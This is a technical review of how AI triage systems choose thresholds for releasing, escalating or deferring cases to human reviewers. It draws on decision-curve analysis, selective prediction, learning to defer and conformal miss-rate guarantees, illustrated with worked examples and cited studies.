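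Formulas that assume a perfect reviewer do not account for this. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), for instance, derives thresholds for three actions and assumes that manual review is error-free. In the worked example, that assumption would put the release threshold at 0.1% and the escalation threshold at 90%, so a human would have to review nearly every serious case before help went out.

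*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) does allow for reviewer error. Its system predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and in the main scenario a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. With a perfect expert, the system should defer a day predicted to be safe if its risk is above 1%, and a day predicted to be warm if its risk is below 67%. But if the expert is wrong 10% of the time, which is a fairly ordinary error rate, the paper's cost formula gives thresholds of 1.4% and 13% for a system that is free to raise the alarm at any level of risk.

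Delay during review has the same effect as a higher miss rate. Suppose that waiting does a share *h* of the harm of a miss, even when the reviewer then recognises the emergency. The average harm from deferring an emergency rises from *mM* to (*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*)*M*, the same as if the reviewer missed a share *m* + (1 − *m*)*h* of emergencies and the wait did no harm. If *h* is 0.2, a miss rate of 10% becomes an effective 28%. The escalation threshold drops from 6.5% to 2.4%, while the release threshold only rises from 0.33% to 0.42%. For a cardiac arrest, a few minutes in a queue could do nearly all the harm of a miss, in which case even an excellent reviewer would not justify the wait.

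A nurse can still review a case after escalation. They can call the patient back while the ambulance is on its way and cancel the ambulance if the call was a false alarm. Each false alarm then wastes fewer resources, so the escalation threshold should be even lower.

### Testing a threshold on past cases

The formulas assume that the estimated risks are right. The standard way to check whether a threshold would have worked on real cases is a measure called net benefit:

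net benefit = (true alarms / *n*) − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the threshold. Under the two-action rule, *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *F*/*M*, so the formula counts the emergencies caught and subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by *F*/*M*. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine trader who converts costs in euros into dollars before calculating profit. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to catching seven emergencies per 100 cases with no false alarms.

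A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because reasonable people disagree about how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. It also plots two policies that need no model, raising an alarm for every case and raising none. In an invented example by Vickers and colleagues, a model that selects men for prostate biopsy has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where a biopsy for everyone is better. Someone worried enough about missing a cancer to want a biopsy at such a low risk should not rely on an imperfect model to rule it out.

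Poor calibration affects net benefit but not the AUC. At a threshold of 0.5%, the calibrated version of the invented triage system has a net benefit of 86 caught emergencies per 10,000 cases, after deducting for false alarms. Dividing all its scores by ten reduces this to 73. Raising an alarm for every case gives 50.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves that a model beats an alarm for everyone exactly when the share of emergencies among the cases below the release threshold is lower than the threshold itself. A service can check this with one division if it finds out what happened to the people it released. The test is weak because it averages risky cases with very safe ones. The system with the shrunken scores passes it, since 26 emergencies among 9,700 released cases is 0.27%, below the threshold of 0.5%. Yet 1,700 of those cases had an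 emergency rate of 1.3% and should have gone to a human. A service should therefore also check the cases just below the threshold separately.

The same reasoning works for dispatch codes, without a model. ESO (2024), which sells software to ambulance services, suggests looking for codes where fewer than 1% of patients needed time-critical treatment from the crew and fewer than 5% had a time-critical diagnosis in hospital. About 8% of requests had codes that met both limits, and ESO suggests that these requests could safely go to other services or wait for a non-emergency response. A limit of 1% would follow from a cost ratio of 99, but ESO presents the limits as an example and does not derive them from costs.

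### A decision curve from an ambulance service

*Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 38,523 dispatch records from Nanning, in southern China, for adults with symptoms such as chest pain, breathlessness or fainting. The researchers trained a model on the notes that call-takers typed from 2021 to 2024, together with age, sex and the time of the call, and tested it on 10,191 calls from 2025. The model predicted critical outcomes, such as death at the scene or instability that persisted despite treatment. Its AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.681 for a model that used the complaint category instead of the notes.

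Li and colleagues report that their model had a higher net benefit than sending an advanced crew to everyone or to no one at all "clinically relevant" thresholds, but the paper's text doesn't give numbers for those thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* is more useful because it sets the relevant range in advance, at 5% to 30%. It explains that a 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as a needless referral, and a 30% threshold treats it as about 2.3 times as bad.

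The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 calls of four simple policies, calculated from the published Nanning counts. It also shows the cost ratio that each threshold implies.

| Advanced crew for | Critical cases caught | False alarms | 5% (19:1) | 10% (9:1) | 20% (4:1) | 40% (1.5:1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of scores | 791 | 228 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 63 |
| Top 20% of scores | 1,279 | 759 | 122 | 117 | 107 | 76 |
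| Scores above the study's cut-off | 1,774 | 2,024 | 164 | 152 | 124 | 42 |
| Every call | 2,464 | 7,727 | 202 | 158 | 52 | −264 |

The study's cut-off is the best of the four policies at a ratio of 4:1, but at 9:1 and 19:1 it is worse than sending an advanced crew to every call. The two policies break even at a threshold of 10.8%, or a ratio of about 8:1. Hoessly's rule gives the same break-even point, because 10.8% of the calls below the cut-off were critical. Li and colleagues chose this cut-off with the Youden index, which does not account for how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Their decision curve implies that a lower cut-off could beat sending an advanced crew to every call at higher ratios, but a service that copied the published cut-off would not get that benefit.

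The model's risk scores were also much too high. The calibration figures imply that a call scored at 50% had a true risk of about 22%. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted risks, was 0.188, slightly worse than the 0.183 from predicting 24.2% for every call. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimates to a fall in the share of critical cases, from 35.3% in the training years to 24.2% in 2025, and to their decision to give critical cases extra weight in training. They left the scores uncorrected because they mainly wanted to test the ranking. That is reasonable, but nobody should apply a threshold from the formulas to those scores.

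The reported positive predictive value of 57.1% also looks wrong. At the 2025 base rate, the stated sensitivity and specificity imply a value of about 47%. A value of 57% would fit a base rate of about 33%, which is close to the average for all five years.

### What the rule assumes

A release threshold of 0.33% requires good calibration at the bottom of the risk scale, where it is hardest to check. About one in 300 cases with a risk near 0.33% would be an emergency, so a hospital would need to follow up about 3,000 of them to find ten emergencies. Even then, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.16% to 0.61%.

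Yamin and colleagues suggest a way to set a threshold when a model is poorly calibrated. A hospital collects a sample of cases that its own clinicians have reviewed, chooses a cost ratio, and picks the cut-off on the model's scores that would have had the lowest total cost in that sample. This works even if cases scored at 5% really have a 1% risk, as long as the model ranks cases well and the relationship between scores and outcomes stays stable. That relationship may shift if the base rate changes. They write that a "modest sample" would do, which is plausible for their test cases, where at least one in nine was an emergency, but not for a phone line where only one call in 100 is.

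To use the rule, someone also has to know how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Research on tuberculosis suggests that asking clinicians to name a threshold directly is a poor substitute for weighing the harms. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose risk of tuberculosis was below 20% to 50%, whereas thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment were 2% to 3%. In a Rwandan study of 28 health workers, the gap remained when the researchers used the participants' own estimates of those harms. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Clinicians may find it easier to judge the trade-off in concrete terms, such as whether they would review 300 calls to find one emergency.

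A less obvious assumption is that reviewers are equally accurate at every level of risk. An emergency the model scores at 0.5% probably looks harmless to a nurse too, so the miss rate *m* is likely higher near the release threshold than near the escalation threshold. Both thresholds would then be higher than those calculated from a single average miss rate.

Finally, the rule treats all emergencies as equally bad. In a study reported by de Rooij and colleagues, Boyles and colleagues estimated thresholds from clinicians' choices about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For an unstable hospital patient, the choices implied testing above a risk of 0.08% and treating without a test above 23%. For a stable one, the thresholds were 8.2% and 97%. A triage system that used one pair of thresholds for both patients would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

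When there are several levels of urgency, the system needs a table of costs instead of the single ratio. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, has three levels: treat here, refer today and refer now. If a patient needs immediate referral, treating them on the spot costs 20 and referring them later that day costs 8. Immediately sending a patient to hospital who could have stayed costs 3. The system should estimate the probability of each level and choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

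Suppose two patients each have a 5% chance of needing immediate referral. The first also has a 15% chance of needing referral today, so referring today is the better choice, with an average loss of 1.2 compared with 1.75 for treating on the spot. The second has no chance of needing referral today, so treating on the spot is better, with an average loss of 1.0 compared with 1.35 for referring today. A threshold on the risk of an emergency could not separate these patients, because that risk is the same for both.

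## How do machine-learning methods choose which cases to defer?

The thresholds calculated so far use one miss rate and one false-alarm rate for the reviewer, as if a nurse were equally good at every kind of case. Machine-learning research offers two ways to choose cases individually. Selective prediction hands over the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, regardless of how well a human would judge them. Learning to defer also takes the human's accuracy into account and hands over the cases that the human is likely to judge better than the model.

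### Handing over the doubtful cases

Selective prediction goes back to a rule that Chow described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad and gives abstaining a fixed penalty *c*, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error. In the two-outcome form given by *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model answers "no" if the probability of "yes" is below *c*, answers "yes" if it is above 1 − *c*, and abstains in between. If sending a case for review is a fifth as bad as an error, the model abstains between 20% and 80%. If it is at least half as bad, the model never abstains, because its preferred answer is right at least half the time.

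El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the trade-off between risk and coverage that such rules create. Coverage is the share of cases that the model settles itself. Risk here means the model's error rate on those cases, not the estimated risk of a single case. A risk-coverage curve plots the two against each other. As the model hands over more of the doubtful cases, coverage falls, and the error rate on the rest should fall too.

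The table shows four points on the curve for the 10,000 invented cases, assuming the system releases the safest cases first and defers the rest.

| Coverage | Emergencies released | Error rate on released cases | Share of all emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.05% | 4% |
| 97% | 26 | 0.27% | 26% |
| 99% | 50 | 0.51% | 50% |
| 100% | 100 | 1.00% | 100% |

The error rate looks excellent in every row. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with a perfect ranking, which hands over exactly the cases the model would get wrong. For the invented system, a perfect ranking would make no errors up to 99% coverage. At 97% coverage, the system's error rate is only 0.27 percentage points higher than that, but those errors are missed emergencies and make up a quarter of all emergencies.

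Researchers can also plot the average cost of errors instead of their number, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) does. The system then decides as many cases as it can while keeping that cost below a limit. Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases to set a similar limit.

### Why confidence misleads

The usual measure of doubt is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most likely answer. If a case has a 3% risk of being an emergency, the model's confidence that it is harmless is 97%, so a rule that leaves every case above 95% confidence to the model will release it. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, releasing the case is the worst of the three options. With the reviewer from the worked example (who misses one emergency in ten, raises a false alarm for one non-emergency in five and adds a loss of a tenth of a false alarm per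 case), the average loss, measured in false alarms, is 3.00 from releasing the case, 0.97 from escalating it and 0.59 from deferring it.

The 95% rule would release the 1,700 invented cases with a risk between 0.5% and 5%, including 22 emergencies. Missing those emergencies would cost 2,200, while deferring all 1,700 cases would cost about 730.

Requiring more confidence doesn't solve the problem, because confidence is symmetric: a 1% risk and a 99% risk count as equally certain. To review every case above the release threshold of 0.33%, a rule would have to require 99.67% confidence. It would also send a case with a 50% risk to review, at an average loss of 5.2, compared with 0.5 for sending help at once. Entropy, another common measure of doubt, has the same symmetry when there are two outcomes.

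The system needs a separate threshold for each kind of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed one threshold per class because Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

In *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study a small model on a device that can pass cases up to a larger one. For a calibrated model, they derive a lower and an upper threshold from the two error costs and the cost of passing a case up. These reduce to Chow's rule when the error costs are equal. The formulas treat the larger model's answer as the truth, so in triage they would defer too many serious cases, as would other formulas that assume an error-free reviewer.

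The paper's main method, H2T2, is for models that are not calibrated, and learns the thresholds while it runs. It keeps a weight for every possible pair of thresholds and lowers the weight of pairs that would have led to poor decisions. It then picks the next pair at random, with probability proportional to the pair's weight. Because the system learns the right answer only for cases it defers, it also defers a small random sample of the cases it would otherwise decide itself. The equivalent in triage is to have staff review a random sample of released calls, which is sensible but slow. If staff reviewed 5% of the calls released by the invented system, they would find about one emergency for every 40,000 calls released.

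In simulations, H2T2's loss was up to 55% lower than that of a single-threshold method, but the improvement was small in a test on phishing websites. On images of breast tissue, the more serious errors fell from 18% to 9.5% of cases, while the less serious ones rose from 10% to 14%. Moothedath and colleagues also gave breast-tissue images to a model trained on chest scans, to test the method with a badly mismatched model. In that test, the more serious errors fell from 38% to below 1%, and the less serious ones rose from 17% to 28%.

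These error rates were measured with a cost of 0.6 for deferring a case, 1 for the more serious error and 0.7 for the less serious one. By the paper's formula, a calibrated model should defer nothing once the cost of deferring exceeds 0.41. Much of the improvement probably came from favouring the less serious error rather than from choosing better cases to defer. A cost ratio of 1.4 between the two errors is also a mild test for a method meant for emergencies.

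### Rare conditions

Some evidence suggests that confidence is least useful for rare conditions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that use health records and chest X-rays to identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The main model had an AUC of 0.739 on all patients. When they removed the most uncertain patients step by step, the AUC on those who remained averaged 0.705. Deferring the uncertain cases seemed to leave the model with cases it ranked less accurately.

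Lechuga López and colleagues attribute poor selective results to poor calibration on rare conditions. Averaged over all patients, predictions differed from outcomes by only 2.1 percentage points, but the gap was 49.2 points among patients who had the condition in question and 8.9 among those who did not. Across three different model designs, conditions with a larger gap among the sick also had worse selective results. They describe the same danger as in the 3% case: a patient with a rare condition gets a low score, the model treats it as a confident "no", and no human looks at the patient.

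That danger is real, but the case against calibration is weaker than it looks. A large gap among the sick may just mean that the model can't distinguish them from the healthy, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have this problem. For example, the useless model that scores every invented case at 1% has a gap of 99 points among the 100 emergencies.

The AUC can also fall when deferral makes patients safer. Suppose the invented system, which is calibrated, hands the 300 cases with a risk above 5% to a human. This removes the 74 emergencies easiest to spot, and the AUC on the remaining 9,700 cases drops from about 0.95 to about 0.84.

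The attempted remedies also suggest that recognition is much of the problem. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that stretches or shrinks all of a model's scores, left the selective AUC at 0.705. This fits what Rabanser and Papernot found, that rescaling rarely changes which cases a model accepts. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the AUC to 0.764, but the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant and the overall calibration error rose to 4.9 points. Cost-based thresholds still need calibrated scores, however.

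### Incomplete records

A model may also be unsure because information is missing. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for emergency departments, where vital signs can be absent and the typed complaint brief or unclear. The method predicts the patient's grade on a five-level scale twice, once from structured data such as vital signs and once from the complaint. It also rates how reliable each source is. For structured data, the rating depends on how many fields staff filled in, with more weight on the important ones. For text, it depends on the length of the complaint and how certain the prediction from it is.

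The method then combines the two predictions, giving less weight to a source that is unreliable or uncertain, and to both when they disagree. It summarises these signals in a confidence score and defers any case that scores below a threshold. Training penalises one-grade undertriage three times as heavily as one-grade overtriage, and the method learns to assign low confidence scores where the expected penalty is high.

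In the larger of two datasets, with 418,100 emergency department visits, the model undertriaged 9.6% of patients when it decided every case. When it deferred the fifth of cases it was least certain about, it undertriaged 4.7% of the rest. The deferred cases therefore included about 60% of the patients the model would have undertriaged. In the second dataset, the undertriage rate fell similarly, from 11.2% to 5.3%.

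The most useful part of the study is the comparison with other ways of choosing which fifth of cases to defer, because most of those methods used the same underlying predictions. The table shows the average penalty for the cases the model kept in the larger dataset.

| How the system chose which fifth to defer | Average penalty on the rest |
|---|---|
| Lowest probability for the preferred grade | 0.315 |
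| Highest expected penalty | 0.239 |
| CRS-Triage confidence score | 0.208 |

Accounting for the unequal penalties produced about 70% of the improvement over plain confidence. The reliability signals and the rest of the score produced the other 30%. A service that can't rebuild its model could get most of the benefit by sorting cases by expected penalty.

Qiang and colleagues tested the method on incomplete records by deleting half of the structured fields or half of the words in the complaint. The reliability scores fell as intended, but the researchers report no undertriage rates for these records, so the study gives limited evidence of how well the method handles missing data. They also treat the nurses' recorded grades as correct, although these are often wrong. No human reviewed the deferred cases, so the study can't show whether deferral would have helped those patients.

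The penalty ratio of three is also low. Raising it to five cut undertriage from 9.6% to 8.0% and raised overtriage from 15.1% to 18.5%, or about two more overtriaged patients for each case of undertriage avoided. Many one-grade errors are trivial, so this trade-off differs from the one between missed emergencies and false alarms. Still, a service that considers undertriage much more than twice as bad as overtriage would want a ratio of at least five, the highest the study tested.

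### Comparing the model with the human

None of these methods asks whether the person who receives the case will do any better. Learning to defer does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a predictor and a deferral rule together to minimise

average of [(1 − *r*) × model's loss + *r* × human's loss]

Here *r* is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it does not, and the loss measures how bad the resulting decision is. If the human's loss is the same for every case, the problem becomes the one Chow solved.

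Training the model and its deferral rule together helps most when the model is too simple to fit every case well. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which a human judges the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained alone to fit both groups fits neither. A model trained together with its deferral rule can leave the larger group to the human and fit the smaller one.

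A computer can't easily minimise this objective directly, because a small change in the model usually changes no decisions and then suddenly flips one. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a surrogate loss, a smooth formula that leads to the same best decisions. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, and the model divides 100% among all the answers. For each past case, the surrogate loss is

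−log(share given to the true outcome) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(share given to "defer")

The first term rewards the model for predicting the outcome. The second rewards it for choosing "defer" on cases like those the human got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the system defers whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model. For example, suppose the cases in a group each have a 30% risk of being an emergency, and a nurse judges 90% of them correctly. The ideal model gives "emergency" a 16% share, "non-emergency" 37% and "defer" 47%, so the system defers. If the nurse were right only 60% of the time, "non-emergency" would have the largest share, at 44%.

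This basic version counts all errors equally, so it has the same flaw as a confidence rule. At a 3% risk, the model's "non-emergency" label is right 97% of the time, while the reviewer in the worked example is right only about 80% of the time, mostly because of false alarms. The system would therefore release the case.

Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version that accepts unequal costs. It weights each answer by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one. With the costs in the worked example, the weights for a past case are:

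| Past case | Release | Escalate | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency the nurse caught | 0 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Emergency the nurse missed | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0 |
| Non-emergency the nurse cleared | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Non-emergency the nurse raised an alarm for | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In 1,000 cases with a 3% risk of emergency, the nurse would catch 27 emergencies, miss 3, clear 776 non-emergencies and raise 194 false alarms. The average weights are then 1.0 for release, 3.0 for escalation and 3.4 for deferral, so the system learns to defer. But the 30 emergencies supply most of the total weight, so a few unusual ones could change which option it learns to choose.

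*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) later showed that a model trained with this surrogate can fit even its training data poorly when every review has a fixed cost, such as a nurse's time. The problem grows with the number of possible answers, so it should be milder for "emergency or not" than for a long list of diagnoses. The paper's remedy is to train the predictor first and fit the deferral rule afterwards, which also suits a hospital that has bought a model and can't retrain it.

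### When the model is equally unsure but the human is not

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that the best rule for any fixed model is to defer a case when the model's loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. The system should therefore estimate both losses for each case. The threshold is zero if humans can review every case that would benefit, and higher if they can't. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), Soen, Thobaben and colleagues add that uncertainty should count as a reason to defer only where it favours the expert.

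Suppose two callers each have a 3% risk of an emergency. The first is calling about her own symptoms, so a nurse can question her and has the usual error rates, missing 10% of emergencies and raising a false alarm for 20% of non-emergencies. The second is calling about a neighbour he can't reach. The nurse learns little beyond the information the model already has, and in calls like this misses half of the emergencies and raises a false alarm for 40% of the non-emergencies.

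| Average loss | Caller with symptoms | Caller not with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Escalate | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Defer | 0.59 | 1.99 |
| Model's best option minus deferral | 0.38 | −1.02 |

The system should defer the first call and escalate the second. A confidence-based method can't distinguish them, because the model's confidence is equally low for both.

The same difference shows which cases nurses should review first when they are scarce. With the usual reviewer, deferral saves 0.59 at a risk of 1%, 0.38 at 3% and 0.16 at 5%. Nurses should therefore take the 1% cases first, and the system should escalate any 5% cases they have no time for. A confidence rule would send nurses the 5% cases first, because the model's confidence is lowest for those.

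Okati and colleagues also proved that a model trained to handle every case can be the wrong model for a system that defers. Their training method repeatedly drops the cases that humans would handle and retrains the model on the rest. That makes sense if humans are always available, but a triage service should be more careful, because the model may have to judge the dropped cases when the night shift is short of nurses.

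### The data it needs

To learn when a human does better, a system needs to have, for each past case, what was known at the time, what the human decided and the true outcome. For a new case, the human's decision and the outcome aren't known yet, so the system has to predict from similar past cases whether the human would do better.

Emergency departments have some of this data. For example, the records of the 5.3 million Californian visits include both a nurse's grade and the patient's later treatment. But those nurses saw the patients in person, which is a different task from reviewing a case that a machine has deferred, and their grades may have affected the treatment. Telephone services are missing more of the data, because they often never learn what happened to callers who got no ambulance.

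The human's miss rate is hard to measure when emergencies are rare. A set of 1,000 reviewed cases with a 3% risk contains about 30 emergencies. If the reviewer missed three of them, the true miss rate could be from about 2% to 27%. In the worked example, deferral beats escalation at this level of risk only if the miss rate is below about 23%, so even 1,000 cases with known outcomes would not show which option is better.

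Most studies of learning to defer simulate the human. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports the first test on medical images with real human readings, using 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Standard learning to defer reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. A version that could also send the radiologist the AI's opinion reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases.

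The second result is weaker evidence than it seems that the method can choose individual cases. A version given only the name of the disease being checked for, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. It had apparently learned which reader is better at which disease rather than which X-rays are hard. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, because each had read a different set of images. Even so, a triage service could start this simply, by measuring how well its nurses and its model do on each type of complaint and setting a separate threshold for each type.

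Earlier results were more favourable. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021) reported that accounting for the model's uncertainty cut the share of deferred cases from 69% to 36% in detecting fluid around the lungs, with no loss of accuracy, though this result is now mainly of historical interest.

Human accuracy also changes during the day, but standard learning to defer treats it as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the paper's method, the deferral rule uses information about whether the human was right on recently deferred cases. This method beat the standard version in tests with simulated experts. It would work in triage only if the service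 found out quickly whether the nurse had been right, which can take days for a patient sent home.

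## Can a system guarantee a limit on missed emergencies?

A service that defers cases by confidence or expected cost doesn't know in advance how many emergencies its system will release. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from labelled past cases, can limit that number. The limit holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, as long as future cases come from the same mix as the past ones. But the best-known version limits the error rate across all cases, not the rate among emergencies that triage needs to control. The version that does limit errors among emergencies needs more labelled emergencies than many services have.

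### Split conformal prediction on nine cases

In split conformal prediction, developers keep some labelled cases out of training and use them only to set a cut-off. Suppose a service has nine such cases, eight non-emergencies and one emergency, and accepts a 20% error rate.

1. Give each past case a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. The non-emergencies had estimated risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 30%, so their surprise scores run from 0.01 to 0.30. The emergency had an estimated risk of 40%, so its surprise score is 0.60.
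2. Sort the scores and calculate the position (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.20) = 8, rounding up where necessary. The eighth-lowest score, 0.30, becomes the cut-off.
3. For a new case, keep each label whose surprise score would be 0.30 or less. "Non-emergency" stays if the risk is at most 30%, and "emergency" stays if it is at least 70%.
4. Release the case if only "non-emergency" is left, escalate it if only "emergency" is left, and defer it if both or neither are left.

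The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same mix as the old ones. If it does, its surprise score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the system keeps the true label. This section follows papers on conformal prediction in calling the chance of keeping the true label "coverage". In selective prediction, the same word means the share of cases that the model settles itself.

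The nine cases also show why this is a poor way to protect emergencies. The system releases patients with a risk of up to 30%, which is far too high if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Tightening the error limit to 10% makes this worse, because the cut-off becomes 0.60 and the system releases everyone with a risk below 40%. Eight of the nine cases are non-emergencies, so they largely determine the cut-off.

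### Three limits that sound alike

A supplier that promises "at most 1% errors" could mean any of these:

- **Overall error rate:** at most 1% of all cases get the wrong label.
- **Miss rate:** the system releases at most 1% of all emergencies.
- **Risk among released cases:** at most 1% of the cases that the system releases are emergencies.

If 1% of cases are emergencies, a system that releases every case meets the limits on overall errors and on risk among released cases, yet misses every emergency.

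The protection that an overall limit gives to emergencies is easy to calculate. Let *b* be the base rate and *a* the limit on overall errors. In 10,000 cases, the system may make 10,000*a* errors, and there are 10,000*b* emergencies. In the worst case every error falls on an emergency, so the system gets a share *a*/*b* of the emergencies wrong. Therefore

coverage of emergencies ≥ 1 − *a*/*b*

and never less than zero. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, derive this bound for a lung-cancer audit, along with the minimum number of labelled emergencies calculated below. At a base rate of 1%, an overall limit of 0.5% guarantees coverage of only half the emergencies, and a limit of 1% guarantees nothing. To be sure of covering 99% of emergencies, the service would need an overall limit of 0.01%, or one error in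 10,000 cases.

Real systems can come close to the worst case. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested split conformal prediction on 15 datasets covering subjects such as card fraud, truck failures and disease. With a single cut-off, the method met its overall target, but its coverage of the rare outcome fell below 1% on the most lopsided data. Using a separate cut-off for each outcome raised coverage of the rare one by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

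Limiting the risk among released cases works better, but the limit is easy to misread. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, studied 5,037 bedside alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Of these alarms, 28.6% were genuine. Their system keeps, silences or defers each alarm, and the guarantee limits the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. The table gives average results for the simpler of their two policies in the larger of their two experiments.

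| Limit on genuine alarms among those silenced | Actual share among those silenced | Share of all genuine alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 17.2% |

Doubling the limit nearly quadrupled the number of genuine alarms that the system silenced. Syed and Yasaei point out that a clinician would ask about the right-hand column, and they advise reading their results at the 5% limit. The gap would be wider on an emergency line, where true emergencies make up much less than 28.6% of cases. At a base rate of 1%, a system could release every case and still meet a 5% limit on the risk among released cases.

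A service that wants to protect people with emergencies should therefore ask for a limit on the miss rate.

### A separate threshold for emergencies

To limit the miss rate, the service looks only at how the model scored past emergencies. Suppose it has nine of them, with estimated risks of 2%, 5%, 9%, 14%, 22%, 35%, 48%, 61% and 80%. These scores divide the scale into ten gaps, and the next emergency's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If the system releases only cases below 2%, the next emergency has a one in ten chance of release. If it releases cases below 5%, the chance is two in ten.

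With eight past emergencies there would be nine gaps, and even the lowest would carry a chance of one in nine, or 11%. No release threshold could then meet a 10% limit, so the system would have to send every case to a human or escalate it. In general, *n* past emergencies can support a limit *a* only if 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*, which means

*n* ≥ 1/*a* − 1

A 10% limit needs at least nine labelled emergencies, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. If 0.66% of calls are emergencies, the service must label about 15,000 calls to find 99.

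Conformal risk control extends the idea from wrong labels to other kinds of harm. The developer defines a loss that has a maximum value *B* and can only grow as the system becomes more willing to release. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, state the rule. Choose the least cautious threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × average loss on past cases + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

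If the past cases are all emergencies, and the loss is 1 for a released emergency and 0 otherwise, the left side becomes (past misses + 1)/(*n* + 1). The 1 added to the past misses counts the next emergency as a miss, as a precaution. With a 1% limit, the rule allows no past misses among 99 emergencies and one among 199.

Pham and colleagues applied the rule to heart tracings with 23 possible diagnoses, using it to limit the average share of a patient's true diagnoses missing from the system's list. At a limit of 10%, the list averaged 2.9 diagnoses and the share missed was close to the limit. They caution that this treats all missed findings alike, although missing a blocked artery is far worse than missing a vague abnormality. Weighting the loss by harm would fix this but require more data. If the worst miss counts as 100 and an ordinary one as 1, keeping the average loss at or below 0.1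 takes at least 999 past emergencies.

*Risk Stratification Through Class-Conditional Conformal Estimation* (2024) tested separate thresholds outside hospital. They ruled out major cardiac events within 30 days better than HEART and HEAR, two scores that clinicians use for chest pain.

Even with plenty of data, a stricter limit lets the system release fewer cases. Suppose again that the scores of emergencies and non-emergencies follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the model has the AUC of 0.874 that Ashour and colleagues found. It could release about 63% of non-emergencies at a miss rate of 10%, but only about 24% at a miss rate of 1%. Meeting the 1% limit would therefore leave staff or ambulances to handle about three-quarters of the non-emergencies.

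### On average, or with high confidence?

A hospital that collects the minimum of 99 emergencies can still have a miss rate above 1%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee is an average over all the samples of past cases that a hospital might have drawn. A hospital with an unlucky sample can do much worse. If many hospitals each collected 99 emergencies and released only cases that scored below the lowest of them, their miss rates would average 1%, but about 37% of the hospitals would have a rate above 1%, and about one in seven would be above 2%. No hospital could tell from its own 99 cases whether its rate was that high.

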